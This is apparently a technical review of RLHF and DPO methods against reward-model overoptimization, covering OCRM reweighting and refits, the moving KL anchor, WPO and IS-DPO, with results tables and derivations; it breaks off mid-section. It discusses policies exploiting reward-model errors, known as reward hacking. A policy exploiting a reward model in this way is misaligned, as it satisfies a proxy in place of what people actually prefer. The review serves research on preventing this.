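Off-policy corrected reward modeling (OCRM), a method from Ackermann and colleagues, uses importance weights to correct the reward model for the current policy, and repeats the correction as the policy changes. In their experiments, it clearly beat ordinary PPO. But a run that kept the original reward model achieved most of the same improvement, and the importance weights for language models were so close to equal that they may have contributed little.

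### The training loop

Every policy update changes the target distribution, so in principle a developer should refit the reward model after each one. That would take far too much computation, so OCRM refits it only occasionally:

1. Sample pairs of responses from the SFT model, collect a preference label for each pair, and train the first reward model with equal weights.
2. Train the policy against this reward model with PPO until it has generated a set number of responses (100,000 in the main language experiments).
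3. Score the stored pairs under the latest policy and compute their weights.
4. Train a new reward model on the same pairs and labels, using these weights.
5. Reset PPO's value function and optimizer, and make the latest policy the new reference point for the KL penalty.
6. Continue training the latest policy against the new reward model, then repeat from step 3.

Ackermann and colleagues count the initial training as the first round, so two rounds include one refit and three rounds include two.

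PPO uses a second network, the value function, to predict the policy's average reward on a prompt and judge whether a response did better or worse than that. When the reward model changes, the value function and the optimizer's running averages of past gradients become out of date, so OCRM resets both.

The KL penalty normally measures distance from the SFT model, because the reward model should be most accurate near the responses it learned from. A reward model corrected toward the latest policy should be most accurate near that policy instead, so OCRM moves the anchor there. If $\pi_{i-1}$ is the policy at the start of round $i$ and $r_i$ is that round's reward model, the policy maximizes the average of

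$$r_i(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{i-1}(y\mid x)}$$

The KL penalty therefore starts each round at zero. With $\beta = 0.05$, a policy 40 nats from the SFT model would normally lose 2 points of reward on average, and changing the reference policy removes that loss.

### A two-dimensional demonstration

Ackermann and colleagues first tested OCRM on the toy problem described earlier, where responses are points in a square and the reward model is too simple to fit the true reward everywhere. This is their only experiment with unaltered weights, and the only one in which they measured the reward model's accuracy. The initial policy is a normal distribution centered on the square, with a variance of 0.7 in each direction.

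With the original reward model, the policy soon stopped improving. OCRM refitted the reward model after every 200,000 sampled points. After the first refit, the reward model ranked pairs of points from the current policy more accurately, and the policy began to improve again. By the end of the third round, after two refits, the policy was close to optimal without any new labels.

The two-dimensional demonstration is good evidence that exact weights can work as the theory predicts when the reward model is misspecified and the policy stays close to the training data. Policies usually do stay close in two dimensions. For example, a policy that moved its center a distance of 1 and reduced its variance to 0.1 would be only 1.8 nats from the initial policy. Language policies often move tens of nats, and at that distance exact weights leave almost no effective data. The demonstration therefore doesn't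 show whether the much flatter weights used for language models also work.

### Results with language models

In their language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues used the gold-model setup of Gao and colleagues. Each SFT model wrote 278,496 pairs of responses, and an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model labeled them. The two tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and answering chatbot requests from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset from which the researchers had removed the long examples.

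The policies came from two open model families, Pythia and Qwen 2.5. The table shows each policy's gold win rate, which is how often the gold model scored the policy's response above the dataset's reference response.

| Task and model | SFT | DPO | PPO | OCRM, two rounds | OCRM, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 31.6% | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
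| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 70.3% | 64.9% (GRPO) | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 12.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 1.5B | 39.3% | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

On summaries, PPO and three rounds of OCRM both trained on 300,000 generated responses, so longer policy training doesn't explain OCRM's advantage. The first row averages three random seeds, each with its own SFT model and set of comparisons. The standard deviation across seeds was 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for three rounds of OCRM, so the 10.7-point gap is very unlikely to be chance.

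Every other row comes from a single run. The chat results are the weakest because their gains, 3.2 and 3.4 points, are about as large as the variation between seeds on the summarization task. With Pythia 1B, the third round slightly lowered the chat win rate.

The largest gain, 28.1 points with Pythia 2.8B, is partly due to a poor PPO baseline. PPO did much worse with this model than with the smaller Pythia 1B, and worse than DPO. Ackermann and colleagues used the same KL coefficient for both models, so PPO might have done better with a different one. They didn't tune the coefficient for OCRM either.

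Resetting the value function can't explain the 14.9-point gain in the Pythia 6.9B run, because that run used GRPO, which has no value function and instead compares each response with others to the same prompt. The reward model in this run had 1 billion parameters, so OCRM also worked when the policy was much larger than the reward model.

Ackermann and colleagues also compared OCRM with RLP-SPG, which retrains the reward model on the policy's new responses. RLP-SPG samples several responses to a prompt, groups those with the same meaning, and labels a response from the largest group as better than one from another group. On summaries, it reached 57.1% with Pythia 1B and 72.8% with Qwen, less than PPO with both models. So retraining a reward model doesn't always help, at least when the new labels are guesses. The researchers found no public code for RLP-SPG, so they wrote their own version,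 which may not match the original's performance.

### A different judge

To check that the results didn't depend on one gold model, Ackermann and colleagues repeated the summarization experiment using GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to label the training pairs and judge the final policies. The win rate was 30.1% for the SFT model, 57.0% for PPO, 62.9% for two rounds of OCRM and 70.4% for three. GPT-4.1 nano slightly favored whichever summary came first, so in the evaluation the researchers showed it each pair in both orders and counted contradictory answers as ties.

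The improvement therefore isn't specific to the Skywork model. However, in each experiment the same model was both labeler and judge, so a policy could score well by learning what that model rates highly.

One printed example, in which a Reddit user asks what to do about a dog that has eaten chocolate, illustrates the concern. The PPO and OCRM summaries are almost the same, except that OCRM's says the room, not the desk, is a wreck and adds "Any advice appreciated." The gold model gives the PPO summary −9.43 and the OCRM summary −7.06. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that gap implies a 91% probability that the OCRM summary is preferred, which seems high for such a small difference. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that they care more about the gold reward than about human preferences in these experiments.

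### Dataset size, retraining interval and cost

The remaining experiments used Pythia 1B on summaries unless noted, with one seed each. Two rounds of OCRM beat PPO at every dataset size tested, from 25,000 to 200,000 comparisons. This is somewhat surprising because importance weighting usually needs a lot of data, but the weights here were nearly equal, so they added very little variance. DPO beat both OCRM and PPO when there were few comparisons.

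Ackermann and colleagues tried retraining the reward model every 10,000, 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000 responses. The longest interval gave the best final gold score and the best gold score at a given KL divergence. This is harder to reconcile with the theory, because more frequent retraining should help if an outdated reward model is the problem. They suggest that the value function explains the result, because it remained inaccurate for roughly the first 20,000 responses after a reset. With an interval of 10,000, it would be reset again before it became accurate.

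The moving anchor is another possible explanation. Over 300,000 responses, an interval of 100,000 moves the anchor twice, while an interval of 10,000 moves it 29 times. With so many moves, the penalty would do little to limit the policy's total movement. The experiment changed the frequency of refits, resets and anchor moves together, so it can't separate their effects.

The win rate rose from 68.6% after two rounds to 71.7% after three, 74.4% after four and 74.9% after five, with little gain from the fifth round. The policy's responses became slightly less varied. Among 20 responses to a chat prompt, Qwen produced an average of 11.9 distinct meanings after PPO and 11.3 after three rounds of OCRM.

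OCRM adds little time compared with the rest of training. On eight GPUs, PPO took 549 minutes in total and three rounds of OCRM took 653, or 19% more. Generating responses and updating the policy took most of the time in both cases.

### How much did the moving anchor contribute?

OCRM changes the reward model, moves the anchor of the KL penalty, and resets the value function and optimizer. To separate the effects of these changes, Ackermann and colleagues ran PPO with the original reward model and added either the resets or the moving anchor. They ran this test on summarization with Pythia 1B, using one seed.

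| Method | Gold win rate | Average gold score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% | −8.62 |
| PPO with resets | 60.0% | −8.41 |
| PPO with a moving anchor | 67.5% | −7.71 |
| OCRM, two rounds | 68.6% | −7.56 |
| OCRM, three rounds | 71.7% | −7.28 |

The resets added 0.4 points and the moving anchor added 7.9. The anchor's gain alone is 88% of the gain from two rounds of OCRM and 65% of the gain from three. That leaves 1.1 points after two rounds, or 4.2 after three, to be explained by the new reward models and any interaction with the resets.

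Which of those figures is right depends on how long the moving-anchor run lasted, which Ackermann and colleagues don't report. The fair comparison is with two rounds of OCRM if the anchor moved once, or three if it moved twice. In the main experiment, win rates had a standard deviation of 1.7 to 2.9 points across seeds. Runs that share an SFT model and dataset probably vary less than that, but a difference of 1.1 points on one seed is still weak evidence.

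The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty suggests why moving the anchor helps. If training converges in each round, the first round tilts the SFT model by $e^{r_1/\beta}$, and the second tilts the result by $e^{r_2/\beta}$. After $m$ rounds, the policy is

$$\pi_m(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_1(x,y)+\dots+r_m(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

When the reward model stays the same, the exponent after $m$ rounds is $m\,r/\beta$, so moving the anchor is equivalent to a single round with a KL coefficient of $\beta/m$. Three rounds at 0.05 would produce the same policy as one round at about 0.017, which a developer could choose from the start.

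Ackermann and colleagues anticipated this objection and ran PPO with five penalty coefficients between 0.001 and 0.05. A coefficient of 0.03 gave a higher gold score than the default of 0.05, but no coefficient matched three rounds of OCRM in best gold score or in gold score at a given KL divergence. So a weaker penalty alone doesn't seem to explain the full result.

But moving the anchor can do more than weaken the penalty, because real training doesn't converge exactly. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) studied moving anchors separately from reweighting. They found that moving the anchor led the policy to regions where the reward model was more accurate, which improved summarization.

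The proposed explanation concerns the shape of the learned reward. A policy can get a high score on a narrow peak, where a small change to the response changes the score a lot, or on a broad plateau. If true preferences change gradually between similar responses, a very narrow peak is probably an error in the reward model. Moving the anchor appears to favor flatter regions, and directly penalizing the size of the policy's gradient worked even better. The supporting theory covers continuous actions, not text, and doesn't rule out broad regions where the reward model is wrong. But the experiments suggest how reward accuracy can improve without changing the reward model.

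*Scaling Up RL* (2025) also moves the anchor, but for reasons unrelated to reward models. In its long training runs for reasoning models, the KL penalty came to dominate the loss and the policy's updates shrank. Periodically moving the anchor to a recent copy of the policy and resetting the optimizer allowed the model to keep improving. PPO on summaries may have stalled for a similar reason.

### Did the weights matter?

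In all the main language experiments, Ackermann and colleagues used relative weights with a 10% target share and raised them to the power 0.001. A relative weight can't exceed 10 with this target share, and $10^{0.001} \approx 1.002$, so no pair could gain more than about 0.2% in weight. Pairs that the new policy was unlikely to write lost more than that. For example, a pair with a log weight of −80 kept about 92% of its original influence.

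Ackermann and colleagues describe this power, 0.001, as roughly equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the token ratios in their chat data, where responses have up to 106 tokens. But two responses of that maximum length have 212 tokens in total, so the geometric mean corresponds to a power of $1/212$, or about 0.005. A power of 0.001 is about a fifth of that and would match a pair with 1,000 tokens in total.

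They also tested larger powers with two rounds of OCRM. The table compares the win rates with the spread of the weights, calculated under the log-normal approximation for a policy 40 nats from the SFT model.

| Power | Weight of the heaviest pair relative to the lightest | Gold win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.12 | 74.3% |
| 0.003 | 1.4 | 70.0% |
| 0.01 | 3.2 | 74.3% |
| 0.03 | 32 | 72.2% |

These runs used tempering without relative weights. Adding relative weights at a power of 0.001 gave 74.4%, so they made no real difference.

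Stronger corrections did not help more, as they should have if the correction caused the improvement, at least until the weights became too uneven. Almost equal weights did as well as weights with a threefold range, and the dip at 0.003 looks like variation between runs. Ackermann and colleagues interpret the same numbers as evidence that the choice of power matters, but they tested each power only once.

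Every power beat PPO, which scored 64.4% in this comparison. Since the size of the correction made so little difference, a power of zero might have done just as well. This would mean retraining the reward model with equal weights while keeping the anchor moves and resets. Neither the preprint nor the version that Ackermann and colleagues published at the Conference on Language Modeling in 2025 reports this experiment. It would take slightly less compute than an ordinary OCRM run because the weights wouldn't need to be calculated.

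Retraining with equal weights could help for reasons unrelated to distribution shift. If each new reward model starts with a different random output layer or is trained on the comparisons in a different order, it will make somewhat different errors, and responses that exploited the first reward model may not exploit the second. In the formula for $m$ rounds, the policy depends on the sum of the reward models, so OCRM behaves like PPO against their average with a KL coefficient of $\beta/m$. If three reward models had independent and equally large errors, their average would have a third of the error variance of a single model.

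The reward models' errors wouldn't be fully independent, because the models learn from the same comparisons. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe earlier work in which combining several reward models reduced overoptimization, but policies still exploited features that all the models wrongly rewarded. Averaging could therefore explain some of the gain that remains after moving the anchor, but probably only a limited amount.

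The parameters each refit starts from matter because starting from the previous reward model would amount to an extra pass through the same comparisons, which would change the scores even with equal weights. Ackermann and colleagues say that reward models start from the SFT model's parameters, but don't say whether this also applies to each refit. The running times suggest that it does, or at least that each refit is a full training run, because the first reward model and each refit all took 42 minutes to train.

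The weights may still have helped, since OCRM beat the moving anchor, the resets and every weaker KL penalty that Ackermann and colleagues tried. There is also a theoretical reason to use mild weights. In Shimodaira's analysis, weights between equal weights and exact importance weights work better when data are limited.

A policy update makes a response more likely if it scores above the average for its prompt and less likely if it scores below. Ono and colleagues argue that overoptimization often happens because the reward model puts a response on the wrong side of that average, and that a slight change to the reward model can move some responses to the other side. A 12% difference in weight between comparisons could therefore change the direction of some updates. So could a different random seed, which is another reason to compare OCRM with equal-weight retraining.

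A more direct test would measure whether reweighting makes the reward model more accurate on the current policy's responses. Ackermann and colleagues say that OCRM improves this accuracy, but they measured it only in the two-dimensional problem. For language models, they could have sampled new pairs from each policy and ranked them with the gold model, without any new human labels. Instead, they reported only the final policies' scores, which also reflect the moving anchor.

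## Does weighting comparisons by the policy's own likelihood improve DPO?

Weighting each comparison by how likely the current policy is to write its responses improved direct preference optimization (DPO) in the experiments that introduced the method, which used responses from other models. Later results have been mixed. The weight isn't a true importance weight, because it leaves out how likely the responses were under the policy that generated them.

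### The reward model inside DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023 as a way to train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It starts from the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, in which $Z(x)$ is a constant for each prompt. Solving that formula for the reward, as *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) does in its summary of DPO, gives

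$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. The first term is the policy's *implicit reward*. Putting it into the usual reward model loss gives the DPO loss:

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

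Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has raised the preferred response's log-probability by 3 nats and lowered the rejected one's by 7. The implicit rewards are 0.3 and −0.7, so the model predicts that 73 people in 100 would prefer the first response. The prediction would be the same if the log-probabilities had instead fallen by 5 and 15 nats. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation notes that DPO typically widens the gap by making rejected responses less likely, not by making preferred ones more likely.

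DPO is reward model training in which the policy is also the reward model. Multiplying a pair's loss by a weight changes which comparisons the implicit reward fits best, just as it would for a separate reward model. OCRM computes its weights once per refit, but each DPO update changes both the reward and the distribution it should fit.

### Weighted Preference Optimization

Zhou and colleagues proposed Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO) in 2024. It builds on the thought experiment described earlier, in which the current policy writes new pairs and only those that already have a label are kept. Nobody could do this in practice, because a policy almost never reproduces a long stored response word for word. Instead, a developer can multiply each stored pair's DPO loss by the product of the current policy's likelihoods for the two responses.

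The full likelihood of a response is far too small to use directly. If 200 tokens have an average log-probability of −0.5, the response has a likelihood of $e^{-100}$. WPO uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.61 in this case:

$$w(x,y) = \big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]^{1/|y|}$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in $y$. The loss for a pair is $w(x,y_w)\,w(x,y_l)\,\ell_{\text{DPO}}$. Normalizing by length makes the weights much more equal than whole-response probabilities would.

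WPO detaches the weights from the gradient, so each update treats them as constants. Otherwise, the policy could reduce its loss on a pair by making both responses less likely, without learning which is better. The weights still change between updates because WPO recomputes them from the latest policy. This takes little extra computation, since DPO already needs the same log-probabilities. Hugging Face's DPO tool offers WPO-style weights as an option, off by default.

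The basic weight has a flaw, which is that it rewards confidence. A policy might give an average probability of 95% to the tokens it writes in an arithmetic answer, but only 30% to those it writes in a poem. Both responses are its own work, yet a pair of such arithmetic answers would get ten times the weight of a pair of such poems. Zhou and colleagues therefore tried two adjustments, which they call alignment. *Greedy alignment* divides each token's probability by that of the most likely token at the same point:

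$$w_{\text{greedy}} = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\max_v \pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)$$

*Sampled alignment* divides it by the average probability of a token that the policy would sample there, which is the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible tokens $v$:

$$w_{\text{sampled}} = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\sum_v \pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})^2}\right)$$

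The table shows the calculation for a three-token response. At the second step, for example, the squared probabilities add up to $0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38$, and $0.3/0.38 \approx 0.79$.

| Step | Probabilities of the possible tokens | Probability of the token in the response | After greedy alignment | After sampled alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.79 |
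| 3 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.15 |
| Weight (geometric mean) | | 0.55 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

This response contains the policy's most likely token at two positions and its second most likely token at one, which is ordinary for sampled text. Sampled alignment gives it a weight of 1.00, while greedy alignment gives a weight of 1 only to a response made entirely of most likely tokens.

*InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with sampled alignment, the policy's own responses usually have weights above 0.9 and other models' responses have weights below 0.6. A pair of responses that each have a weight of 0.9 counts a little over twice as much as a pair that each have a weight of 0.6. WPO is thus a mild correction compared with exact importance weights, which can differ by many orders of magnitude.

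### The original results

Zhou and colleagues trained on the UltraFeedback pairs, which other models had written, and averaged their results over five random seeds. They tested the policies on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a GPT-4 model. Its length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's preference for longer answers.

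| Model | DPO | WPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 20.6% | 24.4% | 3.8 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 28.2% | 33.8% | 5.6 points |

The gains were smaller when the training data also included the policy's own responses. This would be expected if the weights correct a mismatch between the data and the policy, because including those responses reduces the mismatch. Sampled alignment generally did better than the basic weight and the other kind of alignment, and Zhou and colleagues adopted it as the standard version.

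Zhou and colleagues also tried weighting by the likelihood of only one of the two responses. Using only the rejected response's likelihood produced most of the gain, while using only the preferred response's often did worse than ordinary DPO. They concluded that it matters more for the rejected responses to resemble the policy's own output than for the preferred ones to do so.

This result casts some doubt on the idea that WPO works by correcting covariate shift, because a true pair weight doesn't depend on which response the labeler chose.

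Another possible explanation is that weighting by the rejected response's likelihood keeps DPO from further suppressing text the policy already almost never produces, which could disturb the rest of the policy's behavior. Suppose a rejected response is a single token with probability $p$. DPO lowers the token's raw score (its logit) with a gradient proportional to $1-p$, which is close to its maximum when the token is already very unlikely. At $p = 0.001$, this factor is 0.999. Multiplying by the likelihood changes it to $p(1-p)$, or about 0.001.

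Weighting comparisons by the likelihood of the preferred response reduces the influence of good responses that the policy is unlikely to write, even though the policy may have the most to learn from them.

### The missing denominator

WPO keeps only the numerator of the importance weight. Ackermann and colleagues object that this is correct only if the data-generating policy was equally likely to produce every response, and that the alignment variants have the same basic problem.

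Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, each a single token. The data-generating policy writes A 80% of the time, and the current policy writes it 30% of the time. Weighting the stored responses by the current policy's likelihood gives A a share of

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 63\%$$

when its share should be 30%. The weights cause an error even if the policy hasn't changed at all. Exact importance weights would then all equal 1 and leave A at 80%, but likelihood weights raise it to 94%. Alignment makes no difference here because it divides both weights by the same number. It corrects for differences in confidence between prompts, or between points in a response, but not for how often each response appears in the data.

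Likelihood weights would give the right proportions if the dataset contained every possible pair exactly once. When a pair is repeated, its copies together get too much weight. Exact duplicates are rare in long text, but near-duplicates of a favored answer can cause the same error.

The best argument for leaving the source model's likelihood out of the denominator is that it is often unknown, as it is for the GPT-4 responses in UltraFeedback. Ackermann and colleagues accept that assuming a uniform source may be reasonable in such cases, but they point out that developers usually have the model that generated their comparisons. Those developers can weight DPO by the full ratio, as *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) does.

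Even when the denominator is unknown, though, the numerator alone may be a poor estimate of the ratio. WPO is easier to defend as a rule of thumb that gives less weight to text the policy is unlikely to write, and whether it helps is an empirical question.

### A rerun on summaries and chat

Ackermann and colleagues included WPO among the baselines for OCRM. The table compares the gold win rates of DPO and WPO.

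| Task and model | DPO | WPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 47.0% | +3.3 |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 76.1% | 77.1% | +1.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 64.5% | −0.3 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 71.5% | +1.2 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 10.9% | −1.5 |
| Chat, Qwen 1.5B | 67.6% | 64.5% | −3.1 |

WPO beat DPO in three settings and lost in three, with an average difference of 0.1 points. Ackermann and colleagues describe WPO's improvement over DPO as consistent, which their table contradicts. In the first row, the standard deviations across seeds were 0.7 points for DPO and 2.2 for WPO. They also used this setting to choose $\beta$ for both methods, trying four values. The other differences come from single runs and could easily be noise.

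This wasn't the most favorable test for WPO. Zhou and colleagues designed WPO for responses from other models, but here the SFT model had written all the responses being compared, so the data matched the policy when training began. Ackermann and colleagues also used the basic length-normalized weight without alignment because, they said, the public code contained no other version.

Both methods got worse when training continued beyond 100,000 examples, so the table reports results from that point. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that the policies may have overfitted to the training prompts, but they didn't test this.

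### Mixing in a stronger model's responses

Wang and colleagues used WPO while studying a different way to narrow the gap between data and policy. Their method takes the first few tokens of a response from a stronger model, Qwen2.5-72B, and has the policy write the rest. They also tried having the policy rewrite the stronger model's full response in its own words. For each prompt they generated five responses, scored them with a reward model and paired the best with the worst.

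The table compares DPO and WPO on data built the same way. The average weight measures how closely the responses match the policy. Arena-Hard is a second benchmark, with 500 difficult prompts.

| Model and data | Average weight | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, WPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, WPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, continued responses | about 0.9 | 71.9% | 73.1% | 60.8% | 63.7% |
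| Gemma 2 9B, rewritten responses | 0.68 | 68.4% | 75.7% | 56.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, continued responses | about 0.9 | 50.6% | 37.4% | 37.9% | 26.7% |

The Gemma results support the original argument for WPO. WPO helped on both benchmarks, and it helped more with the rewritten responses, which matched the policy less closely. On AlpacaEval 2, the gain was 7.3 points for rewritten responses and 1.2 for continued ones.

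The Llama results were the opposite, with losses of 13.2 and 11.2 points. In another run, Wang and colleagues trained Llama using WPO on four of its own responses and one from the stronger model for each prompt, a mixture they considered the best setting for WPO. Llama then scored 16.4% on Arena-Hard, down from 21.2% before any preference training. They suspect that WPO made the model forget earlier training, but didn't establish why this would happen to Llama and not to Gemma. Zhou and colleagues had found their larger gain with a Llama 3 model of the same size, so the model alone is unlikely to explain the failure. Differences in the training data or settings may be responsible.

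*InCo-DPO* also gives a reason why likelihood can be a poor guide to a comparison's value. A lightly trained Mistral 7B model learned more from pairs written by Qwen2.5-72B than from its own, apparently because Qwen's responses were much better. Weighting by likelihood would have reduced the influence of those pairs. The more thoroughly trained Llama and Gemma models, however, learned more from their own pairs than from Qwen's. Whether data the policy is less likely to write should get less weight therefore seems to depend on how much better it is than what the policy can already write.

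### A test on speech

*Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (Vu, Zhao and Wang, 2026) compared DPO and WPO on text-to-speech models that generate speech tokens. The preferred response was either a human recording or the output of a stronger speech model, and the rejected response was the trained model's own speech. The main measure was word error rate, the rate of mistakes in an automatic transcript of the generated speech. The table shows results on recordings from LibriTTS, a public speech dataset.

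| Model and preferred speech | $\beta$ | Before training | DPO | WPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice, human | 0.1 | 3.87% | 4.59% | 4.81% |
| CosyVoice, human | 0.01 | 3.87% | 29.78% | 25.57% |
| CosyVoice, synthetic | 0.1 | 3.87% | 3.27% | 3.22% |
| GPT-SoVITS, human | 0.1 | 9.50% | 18.12% | 13.03% |
| GPT-SoVITS, synthetic | 0.1 | 9.50% | 7.54% | 7.59% |

WPO clearly helped only where DPO made the model much worse, and even there the model ended up worse than before training. Vu and colleagues also used a second test set and a staged training procedure that began with partly human or synthetic speech. WPO had the lower error rate in 7 of the 16 comparisons at $\beta = 0.1$, and DPO in the other 9. These are point estimates, and many of the differences are small.

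The measured likelihoods are consistent with the idea that WPO limits how much training lowers the probability of the original model's speech. When GPT-SoVITS was trained directly on human recordings, the average log-probability of that speech fell by 2.67 nats per token under DPO but only 0.50 under WPO. For CosyVoice with $\beta = 0.01$, it fell by 22.3 nats per token under DPO and 8.4 under WPO. The WPO decline is still very large, so WPO limited the fall far too little in that case.

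Changing the loss worked better than weighting it. APO-zero and NCA, two alternatives to DPO, treat the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses separately, whereas DPO uses only the difference between them. With CosyVoice and human recordings, both kept the error rate between 3.67% and 3.77% at either value of $\beta$, slightly below the rate before training.

Even the DPO baseline in this study had some weighting, because Vu and colleagues multiplied every method's loss by another likelihood-based weight. This weight was largest when the model assigned the preferred speech half the per-token likelihood of its own speech. Replacing it with a constant lowered DPO's error rate from 4.3% to 4.1% and left APO-zero's at 3.6%, so this second form of likelihood weighting didn't help either.

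## Does the full probability ratio prevent overoptimization in DPO?

Weighting each comparison by the full probability ratio largely prevented overoptimization in the experiments that introduced this form of direct preference optimization (DPO). The weights are meant to make the training loss estimate the loss on the policy's own responses, but they probably worked mainly by shrinking the updates once the policy had moved away from the reference model.

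*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen et al., NeurIPS 2025) introduced importance-sampled DPO (IS-DPO). This method multiplies each pair's DPO loss by the density ratios of both responses, so its weight includes the denominator that WPO leaves out. It resembles OCRM, except that the policy acts as its own reward model and IS-DPO recomputes the weights at every update.

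### The penalty inside the DPO loss

DPO has no separate KL penalty, so the only thing that restrains the policy is the shape of the loss. Let $s(y)$ be the log ratio of a response, $\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, and let $\rho = s(y_w) - s(y_l)$ be the difference between the preferred and rejected responses. The DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta\rho)$. Training starts at $\rho = 0$, and near that point

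$$-\log\sigma(\beta\rho) \approx \log 2 - \frac{\beta\rho}{2} + \frac{\beta^2\rho^2}{8}$$

With $\beta = 0.01$, the approximation is still close at $\rho = 100$ nats, where it gives 0.318 and the exact loss is 0.313. The linear term pushes the policy to favor the preferred response. The squared term penalizes large differences between the two log ratios, whichever response the labeler chose.

The squared term acts as a KL penalty if the current policy wrote the pairs. Taking the pairs as given and differentiating only the loss,

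$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\nabla \tfrac12\rho^2\big] = 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[s\,\nabla\log\pi] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[s]\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\nabla\log\pi] = 2\,\nabla \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The middle expression simplifies because the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ over the policy's own responses is zero. That average generally isn't zero over the reference model's responses once the policy has moved away from the reference model, and the result is no longer the KL gradient.

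On old pairs, the average of $\tfrac12\rho^2$ is the variance of the log ratio over the stored responses, which doesn't change if every log ratio falls by the same amount. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, point out that multiplying both responses' probabilities by the same number therefore leaves the DPO loss unchanged. So the policy can take probability from all the stored responses and give it to responses that nobody has compared.

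In the earlier example, where an exploit comes to make up half of the policy's output, every stored response becomes half as probable. Both $\rho$ and the squared term are therefore zero for every stored pair, even though the policy has moved 8.5 nats.

IS-DPO multiplies the loss by the pair ratio, which turns an average over old pairs into an average over new ones. Nguyen and colleagues prove that this restores the KL gradient, though they leave out a factor of 2 that doesn't affect its direction. But the proof concerns averages over unlimited data, and in the exploit example the weighted penalty would still be zero.

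### Four possible responses

Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the argument with one prompt and four possible responses. The reference model picks the responses 50%, 10%, 10% and 30% of the time, and their rewards are 0.5, 1, 0 and 0. For values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1, they trained a policy toward the best policy under a KL penalty. They then compared the gradients of the squared term and the true KL penalty using cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.

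With a large $\beta$, the policy stayed near the reference model and the directions nearly matched. As $\beta$ fell, the unweighted similarity dropped quickly and could become negative, while the weighted similarity stayed high.

The similarity is easy to calculate at the best policy if each response has one adjustable logit. The KL gradient for a response's logit is $\pi(y)\,(s(y) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[s])$, and the gradient of the unweighted squared term is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,(s(y) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[s])$.

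| $\beta$ | Share of the best response | KL divergence | Similarity without weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 0.05 nats | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 0.22 nats | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 70% | 1.1 nats | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 97% | 2.1 nats | −0.04 |

At $\beta = 0.1$, the probability of the response with a reward of 0.5 has fallen from 50% to 3%. A KL penalty would raise it again, because the reference model often generates this response. The unweighted penalty instead lowers it further, because the response's log ratio, −2.7, is higher than the average over the reference model's responses, −4.2.

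Exact weights give a similarity of 1 in every row, and capping the pair weights at 2.7 would keep all four values above 0.99. But this is an easy case for importance weighting, because the response the policy comes to prefer already makes up a tenth of the data and no pair has a weight above 94.

### The capped weight

For language models, Nguyen and colleagues limit the weight to a maximum $\epsilon$:

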